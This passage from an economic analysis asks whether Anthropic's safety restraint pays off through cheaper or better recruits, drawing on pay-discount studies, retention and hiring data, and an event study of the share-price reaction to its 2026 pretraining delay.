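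Besley and Ghatak assume that workers know what each employer's mission is. An insincere company would benefit from workers getting it wrong.

### A hypothetical payroll

If an AI company's 5,000 staff could earn an average of $1 million a year elsewhere but accept 10% less because they believe in its mission, the company pays them $4.5 billion a year instead of $5 billion, saving $500 million. These are round numbers for illustration, not figures from Anthropic's accounts.

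An insincere company with the same staff would save the same $500 million for as long as the staff believed in the mission. A large pay discount would therefore be evidence that the staff trust the company, but not that the company deserves their trust.

The $500 million also comes from the company's whole reputation, so a single act of restraint earns only what it adds to that saving or keeps from being lost. In the earlier example, withholding a leading model cost $2 billion over six months, eight times the entire payroll saving of $250 million over the same period. But if releasing the model would have made half the staff lose faith, the release would add $250 million a year to the payroll until they regained it. A content filter or a short delay could easily cost less than that, in which case even an insincere company would have a financial reason to adopt it to keep its staff happy.

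### What scientists give up to publish

The closest evidence about researchers concerns freedom to publish. Scott Stern studied this in a 2004 paper, which Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for economics students at MIT. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research post after a PhD and looking for a long-term job. Only some employers let their scientists publish discoveries and continue their own research.

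A simple comparison of salaries would be misleading because the best scientists can get both more freedom and more money. In Stern's data, jobs with more scientific freedom paid slightly more on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person, using 164 offers to 66 people who each had more than one. The offers from science-oriented employers were about 20% lower (closer to 17% when the regression result is converted exactly). The pattern also held among jobs outside universities.

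Some of that 20% may not reflect love of science. As Williams points out, a scientist may want to publish in order to get a better-paid job later. The 20% could also understate what scientists would give up to publish, because employers that let them publish may become more productive and share some of the gain with them. If scientists would give up $20,000 to publish but their share of the gain is $5,000, their pay will be only $15,000 lower.

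Comparing average pay at Anthropic and its rivals would not reliably show whether researchers accept less to work for its mission. If the mission attracts unusually good researchers, Anthropic could pay more on average than a rival even though every one of its researchers had turned down a higher offer.

The average discount can also hide large differences between people. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing without extra pay. Those who valued it mainly as a way to get jobs wanted less compensation than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge, and more able scientists wanted higher compensation. If attitudes to AI safety vary as widely, a company might get a large discount from a few hundred people and none from other staff, such as accountants.

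### Experiments on pay and applications

An experiment can isolate the effect of a mission better, because the researcher randomly chooses who hears about it. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two such experiments with people who took short online jobs and did not know they were in a study.

The first experiment used 434 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. While a page loaded, most of them read about the employer's charitable giving and the rest did not. Everyone then stated which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task. The website picked a payment at random and gave the task only to people who had said they would accept it. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, because asking for too much could lose them work they wanted and asking for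 too little could leave them underpaid.

Workers who read a message about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 11% less than the 15.8 cents requested by those who didn't. A difference of that size could fairly easily arise by chance. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from previous employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message reduced that difference by about 6 cents. This pattern benefits the employer, because the largest discount came from the workers with the highest ratings.

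The second experiment involved 79 applicants for data-entry work on Elance, a freelancing site where jobs typically pay hundreds of dollars. Applicants who read that a start-up wanted to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. But a few very high bids explain much of this gap, which was about $30 after Burbano removed the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants. The message also promised customers excellent service and said that the company hoped applicants would "support us in our efforts", which some may have taken as a hint to bid low.

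Workers may have accepted less for reasons that had little to do with the cause. On Mechanical Turk, those who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for about 4 cents less than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense because the employer is a stranger who might refuse to pay. Similarly, a researcher who never thinks about AI catastrophes could expect a careful company to keep its promises about shares or computing power.

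For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry firm. They advertised in 12 American cities and sent a job description to the 1,103 people who replied. They chose at random whether it offered $11 or $15 an hour, and whether it included four sentences saying that the firm served some charitable clients at cost.

| Hourly wage | Applied without the extra sentences | Applied with them |
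|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The four sentences raised applications by about three quarters as much as the extra $4 an hour did, so they attracted applicants about as well as a raise of roughly $3 an hour would. That is a large effect for such a mild claim, though applying for a job doesn't commit anyone to taking it.

The firm then hired 170 applicants to record details of street photographs for up to ten days. According to the researchers' statistical model, those who had read the extra sentences took about 15% less time per photograph and were slightly more accurate, which lowered the cost of usable work by roughly a quarter. They also chose to work fewer hours a day. Hedblom and colleagues calculate that better recruits alone would make spending $1 million a year on social responsibility profitable for a firm with more than 411 such workers.

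In this experiment, a mission worked better alongside good pay than as a replacement for it. Offering $15 and the extra sentences together improved the quality of recruits by more than the sum of their separate effects. An AI company might therefore do best to pay its researchers the full market rate and use its safety reputation to attract better ones. The benefit of its restraint would then not show up as lower salaries.

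The effect of a mission on effort is less certain. Workers were faster and took fewer breaks on days when the website reminded them that they were helping a charitable client. But List and Momeni (2017) employed more than 3,000 people for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and found that 20% more of them shirked their main task when the employer introduced social responsibility. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good let themselves behave worse elsewhere.

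### When staff doubt the motive

Workers also care about why an employer is doing good. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2021) reports a field experiment with an Italian firm in which charitable incentives could backfire when the employer used them to raise effort. The harm was particularly strong when the incentive depended on performance, such as a donation that grew with staff output. An earlier version of the paper (Cassar and Meier, 2017) reports that money did raise effort when the employer used it in the same way. Staff expect employers to use wages to get them to work, but may resent an employer that uses a good cause for the same purpose.

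The backlash was worst among workers who didn't care about the cause. They took the incentive only as a sign of what kind of employer they had, and apparently disliked what they inferred. This fits well with Burbano's finding, where workers also seem to have taken charity as a sign of what their employer was like, but judged the employer more favorably.

If AI researchers react similarly, the payroll saving depends on how confident they are that the company is sincere. Suppose each of the 5,000 staff would give up $100,000 a year for a company they were certain was sincere, and proportionately less if they had doubts. At 90% confidence the company saves $450 million a year, but at 60% it saves only $300 million. A leaked memo that caused such a drop would cost it $150 million a year. The cost could be higher still, because staff who felt used might demand more than they would from a company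 that had never mentioned a mission. Cassar and Meier measured effort, not pay, so the last point is a guess.

Anthropic's leaders therefore take a slight risk when they say that safety is good for business. Investors may find it reassuring, but a recruit could take it as an admission that the company's concern for safety is commercially motivated. Dario Amodei's remark about matching employees' gifts to charity carries the same risk, although a matched gift doesn't depend on how much work an employee does.

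### From data entry to AI research

These experiments lasted between a few minutes and ten days, and the workers knew almost nothing about the employer beyond a short message. Somebody choosing between AI companies can talk to current staff, read years of news coverage and leave if the company isn't what they expected. An insincere company would probably find this person much harder to fool than a worker who had read four sentences in an email.

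The pay differences in AI are also much larger. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which tracks 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, finds that the top 1% of scientists who publish from industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, so many of them evidently accept less openness. This is consistent with Stern's result, since a scientist who would take 20% less to keep publishing would still leave for five times the salary.

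It isn't obvious whether the discount should grow with pay. If a researcher values a careful employer at a fixed $20,000 a year, that is 20% of a $100,000 salary but only 2% of $1 million. On the other hand, people who are already rich can better afford to give up money for their principles. Some of the most safety-minded researchers may accept no discount at all because they plan to give most of their income away. Such a person could take $2 million from a less careful company over $1.5 million from a careful one, and donate the extra $500,000 to safety research.

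Others might want extra pay to work at Anthropic. Someone who thinks nobody should be building more powerful AI may see a careful developer as only a little better than a careless one, and prefer a university to both. Their m for Anthropic is negative, even if its leaders are sincere.

Safety plays a fairly small role in recent surveys of the wider AI workforce. In 2025 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the news outlet Semafor surveyed 750 Americans who work with AI in technology jobs. Job security was very important to 70% of them and competitive pay and benefits to 68%, but only 43% were very satisfied with their pay and benefits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *New AI workforce faces old system hurdles, study finds* breaks the answers down by role. Research-oriented staff cared most about autonomy and international collaboration, and senior staff were drawn to leadership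 and mission-driven projects. The priorities of people who put AI into use included ethical AI practices and high earnings.

Few of these respondents are likely to be the kind of researcher that Anthropic and OpenAI compete to hire. G42 also concludes that pay matters less to AI professionals than the chance to work on cutting-edge projects and the freedom to experiment. If leading researchers agree, restraint such as delaying a training run could sometimes make recruitment harder, because the company would have less cutting-edge work to offer them.

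People can call both pay and mission very important without saying how they would choose between them. A study using Stern's method would be more informative. It could ask AI researchers for every job offer they received, including equity, and compare what careful and less careful companies offered the same person. It would also need to record how much computing power and freedom each job came with, since a researcher might accept less money for those alone.

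## What hiring and retention data show about Anthropic

Nobody appears to have compared job offers to AI researchers the way Stern compared offers to biologists. Outsiders have only counts of the people who join, stay at and leave each company, and a few pay figures. The counts suggest that Anthropic is unusually good at attracting and keeping people, but they are much less useful for explaining why.

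### Who stays for two years

The best-known figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which calculated two-year retention rates for several companies. This rate is the share of people hired in a given period who are still at the company two years later. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, reports that the Anthropic employees in this calculation joined between 2021 and early 2023. SignalFire also compared how often engineers moved in each direction between Anthropic and its two main rivals.

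| Company | Still there after two years | Moves to Anthropic for each move the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | – |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | almost 11 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 8 |
| Meta | 64% | – |

SignalFire took the retention rates from LinkedIn profiles, so someone who leaves quietly still looks like an employee until they update their profile. For example, two engineers had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta by August 2025, but Jackson found that neither had changed their public profiles. These delays make every company's retention look better than it is, though not necessarily by the same amount. Meta's AI group also has no separate LinkedIn page, so Meta's figure covers the whole company and is a poor comparison for an AI laboratory.

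Anthropic was small at the time, so chance matters too. Suppose each rate describes 150 people. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage typically varies by chance, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of people. That gives 3.3 percentage points for Anthropic, 3.4 for DeepMind and 3.8 for OpenAI. The standard error of the gap between two companies is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

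| Comparison | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and DeepMind | 2 points | 4.7 points | 0.4 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 13 points | 5.0 points | 2.6 |

Statisticians usually want the last number to be about 2 or more before they dismiss luck as an explanation. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI meets that threshold, but its lead over DeepMind is far below it. A two-point gap would meet it only with about 3,200 people at each company, far more than Anthropic had hired by then.

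The real groups were probably not equal in size. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reports that Anthropic had 85 staff at the start of 2023 and OpenAI had 375 that February. Using those numbers instead of 150 barely changes the comparison with OpenAI. But with a group as small as 85, Anthropic's rate depends on whether founders count as hires. If 68 of the 85 stayed, including the seven founders, the rate among everyone else was 61 out of 78, or 78%, the same as DeepMind's.

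DeepMind's 78% retention rate nearly matches Anthropic's, which slightly weakens the idea that a safety reputation keeps people at Anthropic. However, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) mentions reports that DeepMind used noncompete clauses to stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months. Some of the 78% may have stayed to avoid that wait.

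### Why moves can be lopsided

Engineers can move between two companies at a ratio of 8 to 1 even if they like both equally. Suppose one company has 1,600 engineers and the other has 200, and 1% of each company's engineers move to the other every year. Then 16 people leave the large company for the small one, and two leave the small company for the large one.

Hiring rates can have the same effect. Two companies might each have 1,000 engineers and lose 100 a year, who choose at random among 10,000 vacancies across the industry. If one company is growing quickly and has 800 of those vacancies while the other has 100, the growing company will hire about eight of the other's former engineers each year and lose about one to it.

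Pasricha's figures allow a rough check on how much of this applied to OpenAI. During 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. OpenAI had about three times as many staff on average, so more people could leave it for Anthropic. But it also added nearly twice as many people, so it had more vacancies for anyone leaving Anthropic. If the two had been equally attractive and their staff had left at the same rate, about 1.6 people would have moved to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. Allowing for OpenAI's lower retention raises that ratio to about 2.7.

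The 8-to-1 ratio is well above either number, so engineers probably did prefer Anthropic, for whatever reason. But the estimate is crude, and the ratio might describe a fairly small number of people. If 16 engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic and two moved the other way, two more moves to OpenAI would have cut the ratio to 4 to 1. The DeepMind ratio is harder to interpret. SignalFire expected some imbalance there, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team.

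### Newer figures

SignalFire (2026) published another edition in June, but it did not include new retention rates for individual AI companies. The best recent data come from Zeki, a British data company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki left out managers and non-technical staff, so its figures better represent the people a safety reputation is supposed to attract. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results.

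| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Average yearly growth in these roles since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

A company that more than doubles every year will have many more arrivals than departures even if its staff are no happier than anyone else's. If OpenAI and Anthropic each started a year with 100 researchers and grew at the rates in the table, their ratios would imply about 118 arrivals and 21 departures at OpenAI, and about 159 arrivals and seven departures at Anthropic. If Anthropic had also lost 21 people, it would have needed 173 arrivals to grow as fast, and its ratio would have been about 8 to 1. Faster growth explains the difference between OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 and about 8. The remaining difference, between about 8 and Anthropic's ratio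 of 22, comes from Anthropic losing a third as many people.

That calculation combines average growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025 alone, so it could be quite inaccurate. A fast-growing company also has more new recruits, who seldom leave right away. Even so, a gap this large is better evidence than SignalFire's that researchers were reluctant to leave Anthropic.

Anthropic was also the most popular destination for researchers leaving DeepMind in the year to August 2026, taking 25% of them, compared with 21% for Meta and 14% for OpenAI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some papers. Staff also complained that DeepMind had shifted from open-ended science to improving Google's products. These complaints have little to do with catastrophic risk. They are what one would expect from the scientists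 in Stern's study, who accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish.

### Other reasons to join and stay

Shares are probably the most important alternative explanation. Technology companies usually release granted shares in stages, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's value as $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by June. A researcher who received $2 million of shares at the February price would have held about $5 million by June, ignoring any dilution from new shares. A rival trying to hire that person would have had to replace the $5 million, even if the researcher didn't care about safety.

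The share gains of 2026 came too late to affect SignalFire's 2025 figures, but they will make any retention rate for 2026 very hard to interpret. They don't obviously explain why Anthropic does better than OpenAI, whose shares were rising too. They more plausibly explain its success against Google and Meta, which have been public companies for years. DeepMind staff told Nolan that shares in companies that had not yet gone public were part of the appeal of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

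Anthropic's youth may also have helped. People who join a company of 85 get more responsibility than they would at Google, and many of the earliest recruits presumably knew the founders. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) described Anthropic and OpenAI as too small and too new to assess their retention properly.

SignalFire suggested that Claude's popularity with developers was helping Anthropic recruit. It also credited researchers' autonomy, flexible working and a lack of office politics, but did not list safety as a reason.

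OpenAI's troubles could explain part of the retention gap. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, left to found a competitor and hired about 20 OpenAI staff before announcing the company. OpenAI also reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of over $2 million, and $20 million or more in extra equity, to keep them from joining a company founded by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. Such departures lower OpenAI's two-year retention rate whether people left over safety, money or personal loyalty.

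Some people did move because of safety. Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But neither SignalFire nor Zeki recorded people's motives, so their data can't show whether ten people or several hundred moved for that reason.

### Offers accepted

Most people who receive job offers from Anthropic also accept them. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 88% for technical jobs and 95% for sales and related jobs. SignalFire prepared the article with Nick Lewis, who ran Anthropic's recruitment for sales and related jobs. The article credits the company's mission above everything else, though an employer's head of recruiting would be likely to give that explanation.

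Salespeople accepted Anthropic's offers more often than researchers did. If fear of AI catastrophes were the main reason for accepting, the reverse should be true, because researchers are more likely to have worried about the subject. A salesperson might simply want to sell a product that businesses are already eager to buy. But researchers also tend to have more offers from rivals, so the mission could have raised their acceptance rate from 70% to 88% and still left it below the 95% for sales. The sales rate is evidence that a company can have a very high acceptance rate without much help from worries about catastrophe, but not that those worries have no effect on researchers.

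Anthropic's interviews push up both rates. Every candidate has a culture interview, and Lewis said the company was comfortable rejecting excellent people who didn't share its values. Suppose 200 candidates pass the technical tests. Half of them care about the mission, and 95% of those would accept an offer. Of the other half, 60% would accept. If Anthropic made an offer to everybody, 77.5% would accept. If the culture interview removed three quarters of the indifferent candidates, Anthropic would make 125 offers and 110 people would accept, raising the rate to 88% without making the company more attractive to anyone.

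The interview probably can no longer separate the two groups so well. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. An applicant who cares only about the shares can guess the right answer. Some candidates also pay more than $4,000 for coaching, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). One anonymous candidate answered honestly that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

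In 2022 Anthropic had a more demanding test. Ivan Vendrov, who took a junior job there that autumn, writes in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that the recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, as all the founders had done. He said yes, though he couldn't tell whether the offer depended on his answer. Assuming that people keep such a pledge, it is a costly signal to the employer, unlike an answer about a share price, because someone who joined for the money would have to give up most of their equity.

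### Whether Anthropic pays less

The most direct evidence on whether people accept less pay to work at Anthropic comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta offered some AI researchers very large pay packages. Amodei refused to match them. He argued that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg had happened to pick them. He also said that Meta was trying to buy belief in the mission, which he called "something that cannot be bought", and that several Anthropic employees would not even talk to Zuckerberg.

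Jackson names only two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta's new laboratory, though there may have been others. If most of those who received offers stayed, they turned down a lot of money in the short term. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers, so people may refuse Meta without having a special attachment to safety.

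Staying may not have been a financial sacrifice. Suppose a researcher turned down $10 million from Meta to keep $4 million of unvested Anthropic shares. They would come out ahead if the share price rose to more than 2.5 times its starting level, and the company's value grew by about that multiple between February and June 2026 alone. A researcher who expected such growth would have had a financial reason to stay.

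Company-wide figures are just as inconclusive. Anthropic spent more than $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 a month per employee, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The Chinese news site DoNews, summarising a Business Insider report on the amended prospectus, reports that $1.1 billion of this was paid in shares. At that rate, share pay for 5,300 staff averages about $830,000 per person a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that average for roughly 4,000 staff, and Fortune (2026) dates it to 2025.

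Anthropic's figure is 45% lower, which looks like a large discount, but there are several reasons not to treat it as one:

- Companies normally record a grant of shares at its value on the day they make it. If the shares later double, the employee is richer but the recorded cost stays the same. Anthropic's accounts could therefore greatly understate what its staff expect to receive.
- The two companies employ different mixes of people. One with more new sales staff will have a lower average even if it pays every researcher the same as its rival does.
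- The figure leaves out the $2 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity, which some employees would value nearly as much as pay. Adding it once to a year of share grants would raise the average to about $1.2 million.

Salary ranges don't show a discount either. Fore reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. A year earlier, Microsoft had reportedly offered top engineers salaries of over $400,000, plus nearly $2 million in shares on joining. Microsoft made those offers to people it was competing hard to hire, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer at Anthropic could have earned elsewhere.

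Anthropic also does not negotiate job offers, according to Axios. This policy may prevent bidding wars, but it stops the company from paying its most committed recruits less than everyone else, so any discount on their pay is probably small.

Anthropic may save more by avoiding counteroffers. Matching the $2 million in cash and $20 million in equity that OpenAI reportedly offered to keep researchers from joining Sutskever's company would have cost Anthropic $1.1 billion for 50 researchers. Its reputation may have helped it avoid that expense, but the rising value of its shares could have had the same effect.

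There is no good evidence either way on whether researchers accept lower pay to work at Anthropic. The company's reputation could also be attracting better researchers at full market pay, as the data-entry experiment by Hedblom and colleagues would suggest.

### Resignations over safety

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he left without any Anthropic shares because employees had to stay six months before receiving them. He still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

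Coxon's sincerity is more believable because he forfeited the shares, but his complaint was mainly about what the race between companies would lead to. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His view seems close to that of the researcher in the previous section who sees a careful developer as only a little better than a careless one.

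The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports earlier high-profile resignations over safety at both companies and public agreement with Coxon from two current Anthropic employees. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

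Hubinger did not announce that he was leaving too. People who think the industry is reckless can still conclude that they will do more good inside a leading company than outside it. High retention among safety researchers therefore doesn't necessarily show that they trust Anthropic's leaders, and some may be staying because they think those leaders need supervision.

Only a handful of departing Anthropic staff have publicly cited safety concerns, a tiny share of all departures. If 5% to 10% of the company's 5,300 staff leave in a year, that is 265 to 530 people. Others may have left for the same reason and kept quiet, particularly if they held valuable shares or wanted another job in the industry.

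### A company of newcomers

DoNews reports that Anthropic's staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At least four in five current employees therefore joined after the period that SignalFire studied. Even if all 150 people in the assumed group were still there, they would make up less than 3% of the company, so their retention is weak evidence about everyone else's. Nobody can calculate a two-year retention rate for people hired in 2026 until 2028.

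*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, according to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Amodei seems to share the worry. A source told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, and he has said that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture.

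Former employees may remember Anthropic's early days as more devoted to safety than they were. Vendrov describes a lunch in late 2022, when about forty people worked in the office, at which someone said they were all there because they feared an existential catastrophe. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. Vendrov was already becoming discouraged that November because the company was pursuing what he calls "boring use cases like automating customer support" to raise money for bigger models.

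Much of the change may also come from hiring for different jobs. Fore counted more than 500 vacancies in August 2026, of which about 90 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. SignalFire's 2026 edition found that the leading AI companies now have similar proportions of sales, marketing and design staff to older technology companies. Suppose 70 of Anthropic's first 85 staff cared about safety above all, and 1,000 of its 5,300 do now. The share would have fallen from 82% to 19%, and the office would feel different, but the company would employ about 14 times as many people who put safety first.

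The number of safety-minded staff may matter less than how much influence they have. Under the prospectus, employees other than the founders get a special class of shares, but those shares carry votes only on certain matters. Safety-minded employees who dislike a decision will mostly have to argue with their managers or leave.

Anthropic shows no sign yet of becoming less attractive to AI researchers in general. In June 2026 it hired John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, and two of his colleagues soon followed. Its appeal to people most worried about catastrophe, however, seems to be weakening somewhat, judging by Coxon's resignation, the public agreement of some current staff and the accounts of former ones. That evidence comes from a small number of outspoken people. Better evidence would be the retention rate of Anthropic's safety researchers alone and how often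 safety specialists turn down its offers, both compared with 2023.

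## How investors have priced restraint

Since 19 November 2026, anyone has been able to buy shares in Anthropic. The share price is a rough estimate of how much profit the company will make, set by people risking their own money.

If investors expect an act of restraint to cost Anthropic $10 billion in lost sales and bring back $4 billion through customers, recruits and cheaper capital, the company's value should fall by $6 billion when they learn of it. If they expect it to bring back $15 billion, the value should rise by $5 billion. A reliable rise would help critics who doubt Anthropic's motives, because a company that cared only about money would want the same rise.

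Share prices react only to surprises. If investors thought the announcement was 50% likely, half of the $6 billion loss would be in the price beforehand, and the company would lose only the other $3 billion on the day. The price also reflects investors' expectations, while a company's motives depend on the expectations of its managers, who know far more about their next model.

### How an event study works

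Economists use event studies to estimate how much an announcement changed a share price. They start with several months of earlier prices, which show how strongly the share tends to follow the market. This number is called beta. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise by 1.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%. Leaving out a small constant for the share's usual drift, they then calculate:

abnormal return = the share's actual return − (beta × the market's return)

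If the market rises by 1% and this share falls by 2%, its abnormal return is −3.5%.

The abnormal return also reflects any other company news that day, so researchers average the returns from many similar announcements and hope that the unrelated news cancels out. If unrelated news typically moves a share by 8 percentage points a day, the standard error for one event is 8 points, and researchers would need 256 events before an average effect of 1% was twice its standard error. Anthropic has announced only one major delay since its stock market debut, so its own record is too small for this method.

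### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, eleven days after the debut, Dario Amodei published an essay disclosing that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

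Anthropic's other work mostly continued. All its current models stayed on sale, and Amodei said in a footnote that smaller-scale research would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. Investors learned of these measures and the training delay at the same time, so even a perfect event study could not isolate the delay's effect. The pause on releases might well matter more to them because it affects products that are nearly ready to sell.

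Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he also writes there that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. So he presumably expected the delay to bring some commercial return, even if he thought the losses would be larger.

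Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly accepts the claim about sacrifice. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice because of outside pressure.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Anthropic's 14-day delay will make little difference to safety. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model predicts the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group expects the delay to matter more if Anthropic keeps to it while AI takes over AI research, in which case it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks.

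Amodei was writing about his company's schedule and Lifland about when AI becomes dangerous, so Amodei's "far from all" can be consistent with a figure of only two or three days out of a 42-day delay. Anthropic could lose several weeks of sales from a new model and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives, because its researchers keep improving their methods during the delay. The forecast is therefore better evidence about the delay's benefit to the public than about its cost to Anthropic.

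### How the shares moved

Axios' *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) first covered the training delay at 9:07 that morning in New York, 23 minutes before trading began. By the close, Anthropic's shares had risen by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose by 1.45% and the broader S&P 500 by 0.64% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*).

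Anthropic had traded on only six earlier days, far too few to estimate its beta, but the choice of beta makes little difference. Measured against the Nasdaq, the abnormal return is about 14.4% with a beta of 1 and 11.5% with a beta of 3.

The bigger problem is that the shares had been swinging wildly already:

- On 20 November they fell by more than 10% during a wider sell-off of AI shares, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.
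- On 23 November they fell again, while companies that supply AI infrastructure surged on Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested that Anthropic's unusual governance and the supply of its shares were partly to blame.
- On 27 November, the last trading day before the essay, they rose by 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose by 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

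If 8 percentage points is a fair guess at a normal day's swing, 14.4 points is only 1.8 times the standard error. An event study would then estimate the effect of the announcement at between about −2% and +30%. That range makes a disastrous loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a cost of many billions of dollars.

Even an expensive delay could have no noticeable effect on the share price of such a large company. Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion before the announcement, based on the share count implied in 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report. (Valuations that include shares not yet issued, such as staff options, are higher.) If the next model would add $10 billion a year to profits, a six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion, or roughly nine cents a share. Even a $12 billion loss would lower the price by only 1%.

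The abnormal rise, by contrast, was worth about $175 billion, more than five times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A six-week delay seems unlikely to have created that much value. When Anthropic reported disappointing third-quarter revenue in October, the company's value implied by prediction markets fell by only about 4%, according to Mowshowitz.

### Other news that day

Investors had other reasons to buy. 金融界 reports that the technology leaker Jukan had posted rumours of unexpectedly strong recurring revenue in November. The analyst Jeff Pu also forecast that Anthropic's annualised revenue would grow by about 10% that month, from $81 billion at the end of October. Growth had slowed in the third quarter, so evidence of a recovery could easily have moved the share price substantially.

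*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption. The company had not confirmed them when the market opened. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An investor who believed the rumours on 30 November might have bought Anthropic for its models' abilities, without caring about the delay. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also rose that day, by 11.0% and 10.2%, according to 24/7 Wall St. These rises would fit a market worried about encryption, but they do not prove it.

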